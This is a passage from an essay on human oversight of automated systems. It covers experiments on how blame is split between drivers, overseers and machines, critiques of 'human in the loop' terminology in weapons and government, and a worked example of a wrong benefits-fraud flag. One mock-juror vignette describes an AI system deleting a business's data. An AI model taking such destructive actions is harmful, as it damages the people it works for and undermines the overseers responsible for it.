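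Readers understood that the distracted drivers were less aware of the road and therefore less able to take over, but blamed them about 10 points more than the attentive driver on a 100-point scale. Drivers who seemed less able to avoid the crash did not get less blame. Readers blamed the car an estimated 65 points less than the driver, and the manufacturer an estimated 56 points less. They did not blame either one more when the driver seemed less able to intervene.

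Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because a person should not get more blame than their ability to prevent the harm justifies. However, a driver who reads the news has partly caused that inability, much as a drunk driver has. Few people think drunk drivers deserve less blame because their reactions are slow. This objection is weaker for drivers whose minds wandered, since long periods of monitoring make that likely. Readers blamed them about as much as drivers who had chosen to use the screen.

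Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people assign more responsibility to a human who could in theory have switched to manual control, even if the human had no time or ability to do so. This is a cleaner test because the human need not have neglected anything. People would presumably blame the operator of the C-RAM gun, who has about half a second to overrule it, more than someone with no override.

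That is good evidence for the first prediction. It also gives companies a bad incentive, because a manual mode that nobody can use in time may lead people to blame the user without improving safety.

The evidence for the second prediction is mixed. The machine side's lower scores in shared cars support it, since a human's presence reduced them whether the human was driving or monitoring. But Reimann and Kneer ran a second experiment with 520 people, which suggests that the protection is limited. They varied whether the hospital's AI met two conditions for meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018:

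- The system responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive.
- Its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects.

When the hospital's AI did not meet these conditions, people blamed the IT staff and the board more. The effects were clear but fairly small. They blamed the nurse about equally whether or not the system met the conditions.

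Readers who learned about a bad design blamed the people responsible for it, but they did not excuse the operator. Early coverage of the Three Mile Island accident included little about the designers and managers. Reporting their role sooner might have brought more criticism of the company without much reducing the blame on the operators.

### What overseers feel

Readers of these stories judged someone else or an imagined version of themselves, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people do an oversight job and then judge their own responsibility. Each person watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble, for example because of bad weather. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of the actions offered or reject them all.

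The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants the software greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. The tenth flight ended in a crash whatever the participant chose, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

People with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six, although the software had ruled out most of their choices. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, students felt less responsible when they worked with a better machine, even though they could always overrule it.

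The participants given one action were formally approvers, since they could accept or reject it, but they rejected it only 22 times in about 700 decisions. They felt less responsible than the other groups but made better decisions, because in the first nine flights the software always left the correct action available.

Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not rise to compensate. If real overseers react the same way, an organisation could have someone who approves every action, feels little responsibility for any of them, and considers the developer no more responsible. Adding a second option might restore the feeling of responsibility, but Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering choices that make no real difference. Such a choice would make overseers feel more responsible without giving them more control.

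The participants were not professional drone operators, and no real drone was at risk. Someone whose job or licence depends on the outcome might feel responsible even when only one option is available, or might have a stronger motive to deny responsibility.

Together with Arnestad and colleagues' findings, this suggests that the public may blame an operator for having a button, even when the operator feels that pressing it was never a real choice.

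### When the AI cannot be at fault

An AI system cannot pay damages, so jurors who blame one must assign liability elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to that blame. The study recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories. In one, criminals fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice. In another, an AI system deletes a business's data.

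The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

One juror had judged a story about a leaked manuscript as follows:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
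|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| After ruling out the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The victim's share more than doubled and the company's fell, although one might have expected the company to take over its AI's 15%. On a $100,000 loss, a court that deducted the victim's share would award $75,000. It would have awarded $90,000 if the AI's share had gone to the company.

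In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), the company did not take on all of the AI's share of the blame. However, many of these jurors had increased everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found extra blame for the user or the victim in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

Whether 73% or 27% is the better figure depends on what the company owes. If the company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, any share that goes to someone else is a loss to the victim, and 73% is the relevant figure. If nobody in particular should take over the AI's share, it is fair to increase all the other shares in proportion, and 27% is more informative.

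Nguyen and colleagues compare this shift in blame to the moral crumple zone. The comparison works for blame that moves to the user, but the users in these stories had asked the AI to do something and were not there to monitor it. Blame that moves to the victim is a different problem, because the victim may have had no part in running the system.

The jurors paid little attention to the financial consequences. Nguyen and colleagues taught some of them rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes the payment, such as a rule that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned such a rule. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

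### From a survey to a courtroom or an office

Even the mock jurors worked alone, with an agreed set of facts. A real jury hears witnesses, considers disputed evidence, and has to reach a verdict together. An experimenter can state in a vignette that the driver was reading the news, but investigators in Vasquez's case had to work out what she had been doing from electronic records and video from inside the car.

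Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be biased towards absolving carmakers when both the driver and the car had failed. The Florida jury in the Tesla case put most of the fault on the driver, but it also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on the company. The jurors had seen internal Tesla evidence, which people reading a short story in an experiment do not get. The verdict shows that a small gap in blame ratings is a poor basis for forecasting who will pay, though one verdict cannot refute the prediction.

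People also separate blame from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Gabriel Lima and others in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Someone who gives a driver 80 points of blame and a manufacturer 20 may still want the manufacturer to compensate the victim, particularly if the driver has no money.

Employers' decisions resemble these experiments even less, since no participant had to decide whether to discipline a real employee. An employer may have to follow a contract or a union agreement, and may want staff to keep reporting their mistakes, as airlines do. It may also be partly at fault. A hospital board has a reason to emphasise a nurse's mistake that an anonymous participant does not have, because it may otherwise have to admit that it bought a bad system.

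## Proposals to drop or redefine the loop terms

People tend to blame an operator who had an override, even if nobody could have used it in time. Critics of the loop terms think the wording makes this worse, because "a human in the loop" sounds like someone in charge. Some want to drop the terms, while others would keep them but require organisations to explain what the human does.

### Which loop?

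As with adaptive cruise control, a weapon's label depends on what the speaker counts as part of the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that finds its target with its own radar after a pilot launches it. A human is in the loop if it includes the launch, but not if it covers only the interception.

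Joseph Chapa made a similar complaint in his 2024 essay *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*. According to DiNapoli, Chapa described an imaginary swarm of drones that one could call in, on or out of the loop. Senior figures also disagree about when a human is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former head of NATO, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The former military appeals judge James Baker has argued that a human is always in the loop, because someone wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

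Critics rightly complain that speakers don't say which loop they mean, but speakers can fix this by stating what the person does. For example, "A pilot approves every launch" is clear enough.

Wilson and colleagues say that most decision systems contain no loop. A robot's controller sends instructions back to the machine that supplied the readings, but a loan decision draws on data from many sources and is not normally sent back to them. They accept that there is a real loop when people's feedback trains a system, but training isn't oversight. They are probably right that the metaphor is bad, but people often use bad metaphors without being misled, and failing to state what the human can do causes more harm.

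### No minimum for what the human does

DiNapoli's second objection is that the terms set no threshold. Someone who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is someone who studies each target and often refuses.

Rebecca Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop loosely, as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, whether or not that person is useful. They chose this definition because lawmakers tend to think this way. Crootof had earlier argued that weapons with only nominal human involvement should count as effectively autonomous. She has therefore needed both a loose and a strict test of human involvement, for different purposes.

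In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen criticize "on the loop" in similar terms. They argue that nobody can understand all of a complex system's sensors, data and code, and that few people can check code while it is running. Supervisors get bored, have too little time, and face network delays if they work remotely. They may not represent the people the system affects, and their skills fade as machines take over more of the work. Leins and Kaspersen contrast these supervisors with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of an American nuclear attack to be false. Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas many automated systems act in milliseconds.

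Most of these are arguments against giving people impossible monitoring jobs, whatever the jobs are called. Boredom and lack of time also affect people who approve every action, as the insurance doctors did.

Leins and Kaspersen also accuse policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to distance humans further from systems. Their essay gives no evidence of that motive, and at least one user of the term was open about the distance. General O'Shaughnessy used it when he told the Senate that he wanted machines to act without waiting for approval.

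### The people the terms leave out

In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed from one bridge station to another without the crew intending it, and they became confused about who was steering.

The Navy's first report blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. The Navy later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. The NTSB found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system made the crew's errors more likely. Crootof and colleagues add that the captain distrusted the system because of its glitches, so he often ran it in a backup mode that disabled some safeguards. According to a press investigation that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any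 known consequences.

DiNapoli uses the collision to argue that talk of "the loop" draws attention to operators and away from designers. The collision is good evidence that investigators blame operators first, but much weaker evidence that the phrase contributes to this. The description of the sailors as "the humans in the loop" is DiNapoli's own, and he does not show that the term influenced the Navy. The term also played no part when newspapers blamed the operators at Three Mile Island.

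Crootof and colleagues give an example of the wording's effect. In 2018 the ICRC proposed that rules on autonomous weapons focus on the functions of selecting and attacking targets. If the loop consists of those functions, people who build or use software that only recommends targets are outside it, although their work can get someone killed.

### Reassurance without evidence

According to the Providence essay, American defence officials at many events have reassured worried audiences with the mistaken claim that policy always requires a human in the loop.

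An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, suggests how the mistake arises. It quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." It then describes keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions as current policy. But Hicks was talking about responsibility, and a commander can be responsible for a missile that picks its own target.

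Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They say that claims about the benefits of a human in the loop are now so common online that they dominate AI-written search summaries. To counter these claims, they cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. There were losses in decision tasks but gains in tasks that involved creating something. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse.

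That is a demanding comparison, because a team can fall short of its better member and still beat the other one, and an organisation may not know in advance which is better. But the review undermines the assumption that adding a human always improves a decision.

Ben Green made the most serious version of the charge in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected more than forty policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. As Wilson and colleagues quote him, these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee the algorithms effectively. He argues that the policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm, because an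 agency can cite its human reviewer as a safeguard and then blame that reviewer when the software goes wrong.

Green is right that many of these policies assume that human oversight works when they ought to test it. However, Wilson and colleagues overstate his evidence when they say that none of it shows an improvement, because child-protection staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. Having a reviewer also doesn't always protect the organisation. The Amsterdam appeal court discounted Uber's two reviewers.

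### In defence of the terms

"In" and "on" are useful because they indicate what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux's gate and switch depend on this difference. Wilson and colleagues accept that whether a machine acts unless stopped is a real design question, but consider it one of many. For example, someone whose benefits depend on an official's decision has good reason to care what happens when that official is off sick.

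Defenders can also say that everyone knows the terms. Generals, legislators and the CIA's head of AI all use them, and DiNapoli concedes that "in the loop" generally conveys direct involvement. But people who know the terms can still disagree about how to apply them. Rasmussen and Baker, for example, would classify the same weapon in opposite ways.

A better defence of the terms is that people could make them precise. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British training card from the King's Centre for Military Ethics, made with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, defines six positions. Besides the usual three, a person can be "over" the loop, with strategic oversight but little detailed control, "beside" it as a partner, or "after" it as a reviewer. Even with six terms, the card warns that any such claim may mislead unless the speaker specifies the loop,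 and that a person's involvement can change during an operation.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, keep the phrase but tie it to something an auditor can check. They propose mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints whenever an operation crosses a defined threshold of escalation, along with decision logs. An auditor could use the logs to confirm that a checkpoint took place, but not that the person there thought about the decision. A long run of one-second approvals would suggest that they hadn't.

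### The replacement is vague too

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace the loop terms with "meaningful human control" over how it develops, selects and attacks targets. He compares four definitions of the phrase that organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017. Three require some way for a person to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, does not, and neither does DiNapoli's own, under which control is meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes.

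On this definition, the C-RAM gun could be under meaningful human control even when it fires with nobody involved, because engineers built their judgment into its software and tested it. Human Rights Watch used the same gun to illustrate how little a human on the loop may be able to do, so the term "control" can be used as loosely as "the loop".

DiNapoli regards the phrase's vagueness as a strength. He compares it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, a standard that adapts to new situations. The comparison leaves out that courts gave that standard its meaning by applying it to many accidents and publishing their reasons. Few disputes over autonomous weapons are likely to reach a court, so the phrase could stay vague for a long time. It might become clearer in civilian government, where people can appeal decisions.

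### One wrong fraud flag

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to find possible fraud. An employer reports a hospital cleaner's March wages twice. The software adds the two entries and flags the cleaner for hiding income. An officer sees his name, a risk score and a button marked "confirm". She has 40 cases to get through before lunch, and she confirms the flag. The agency stops his housing payments.

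Removing "human in the loop" from the agency's manual and calling the officer a "fraud decision lead" would not change who has to answer for the decision. If the cleaner appeals, the agency still has to defend it. The officer may have to explain herself to her manager, and the software company answers to the agency under its contract, if at all.

### Sorting arrangements by what the human can change

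Chiodo and colleagues would classify the officer's job with a tool from the theory of computation. They treat the software as a machine that can put questions to an outside source, and the human as that source. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. This gives three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real questions, and the human can only let it finish or stop it.
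- In endpoint action, it asks one real question at the end, and the human's answer is the result.
- In involved interaction, the human and the machine pass the work back and forth, with no limit set in advance.

If refusing the flag only halts the process, the officer is a trivial monitor, like the recruiter who could only click "confirm", because a halt does not count as an output. That is a strange result in the cleaner's case, since a halt would have kept his rent paid. Someone who can only say no may still have a great deal of power over the person affected.

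The categories are more useful for redesigning the job. The agency could let her choose between dismissing the flag, asking for payslips and stopping the payments. This would be endpoint action. Or it could let her delete the duplicate wages, have the software recalculate the score, and then query something else. Chiodo and colleagues prefer the second arrangement because it gives the human the most influence, but they warn that it also makes it harder to trace who caused a mistake, even with a log. That may be true of a long exchange, but someone reading the log would quickly find a duplicated month of wages.

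They are also wary of holding the human solely liable unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. When nobody can trace the cause, they suggest that courts might learn from British asbestos cases. In 2006 the House of Lords held that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos were each liable for their share of the exposure, although nobody could prove whose fibres had caused the cancer. An employer responsible for 30% of the exposure would pay 30% of the damages. Parliament changed the rule for that cancer the same year, letting a victim recover the full amount from any one of the liable employers. In the cleaner's case, the employer, the software company and the agency all contributed in different ways, so it is hard to see what could replace years of exposure as the measure of each one's share.

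Calling the officer a trivial monitor does not by itself change who must answer to the cleaner. The label would change that if a law barred agencies from naming a trivial monitor as the decision-maker. European courts already come close to such a rule when they ask whether a reviewer had any real influence.

### Giving the officer a stated job

The Providence essay objects that the loop terms start with the machine's task and then find a place for the human. It proposes starting with the human's task and asking where a machine could help. The officer's task is to find out whether the cleaner was overpaid. Software designed for that task would show her the two identical wage entries, which a risk score conceals.

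Crootof and colleagues similarly want lawmakers to specify why the human is there, or to make organisations do so. What the officer needs depends on the answer:

| Her stated role | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Correct errors | The wage records, enough time, and the power to reject the flag |
| Give reasons for the decision | An explanation of the flag, but not necessarily the power to change it |
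| Treat the claimant with respect | Probably a conversation with him |
| Slow the process down | Only a place in the queue |
| Take the blame | Her name on the letter |

No agency would admit to the last of these roles, so Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators reward organisations for describing the human's role accurately, for instance with lighter scrutiny. Under their proposal, organisations that don't would face fines or a presumption in court that they acted in bad faith.

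This remedy changes what the agency must answer for only if such a penalty is enforced; otherwise, the declaration is just another description of the officer's role. If the agency had declared that the officer corrects errors, the cleaner's lawyer could ask why the officer's screen showed no wage records. The agency would then have to defend how it designed the officer's job, as well as one bad decision.

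A stated role also fails if the officer's incentives contradict it. Crootof and colleagues describe NarxCare, software that American doctors consult about a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution. The benefits officer could be in a similar position if she would be disciplined for clearing a real fraudster but face no consequences for confirming a wrong flag.

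Crootof and colleagues want rules for the whole system of people, software and management. One of their models is US railway regulations, which require companies that design automatic systems for stopping trains to limit how much information the operator has to process and to give warnings in time to act. The companies must also record their assumptions about human performance, so that others can later compare them with what happens in service.

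A benefits agency under a similar rule might record that it expects officers to catch nine wrong flags in ten. If they caught only two, the managers would have to explain why. Crootof and colleagues accept that such costly rules may be harder to justify outside railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, which have expert regulators and can kill people when they fail. But losing the money for rent is serious enough to justify at least keeping that record.

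### Making meaningful control the rule

DiNapoli limits his proposal to targeting, but his way of assigning responsibility could also be applied to the cleaner. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the description was wrong or too broad, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the people who designed and tested it may be responsible. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be at fault.

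The officer had no meaningful control over the flag, because she could not understand how the software had produced it. Investigators would therefore look at what happened before she clicked. The employer sent the wages twice, the designers did not make the software check for duplicates, and perhaps the agency knew of the problem and never warned its officers. Considering these failures is fairer to the officer than blaming her alone, but it leaves several parties partly responsible, and each can blame another.

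DiNapoli writes that accountability "naturally flows" once the state has ensured meaningful control. That is optimistic, and he acknowledges that responsibility may be hard to establish without good records. He says little about what follows if the state has not ensured control, as in the cleaner's case.

"Meaningful control" would help the cleaner only if it were a binding rule rather than a statement of principle. The agency then could not lawfully run the software unless someone understood it and could shape its results, and the cleaner could challenge the whole arrangement without having to work out which individual was at fault.

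### Proof before adoption

Green proposes moving from oversight by individuals to oversight by institutions. As Crootof and colleagues summarise the proposal, lawmakers should require agencies or their suppliers to test whether people can work with an algorithm as intended before anyone adopts it. Wilson and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone who reads that a system has a human in the loop should ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect.

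The benefits agency could test its officers on 200 old cases whose correct outcomes it already knew, including 40 that the software had wrongly flagged. If the officers rejected only four of those 40 flags, the agency could no longer present them as a safeguard. It would have to redesign their job, improve the software or stop using it.

Of these remedies, this one does the most to change who is accountable. The senior officials who want the software would have to justify it before it harmed anyone, and if they went ahead on weak evidence, a document could be used against them. The officer's click would matter much less. The cleaner would get no money from the test, though, and would still need his appeal.

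An agency that tests its own project also has a reason to make the test easy, so someone outside the agency should check the method. The workload has to be realistic. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. A trial in which each officer reviews ten cases in a quiet room would show very little about how well she reviews 40 in a morning.
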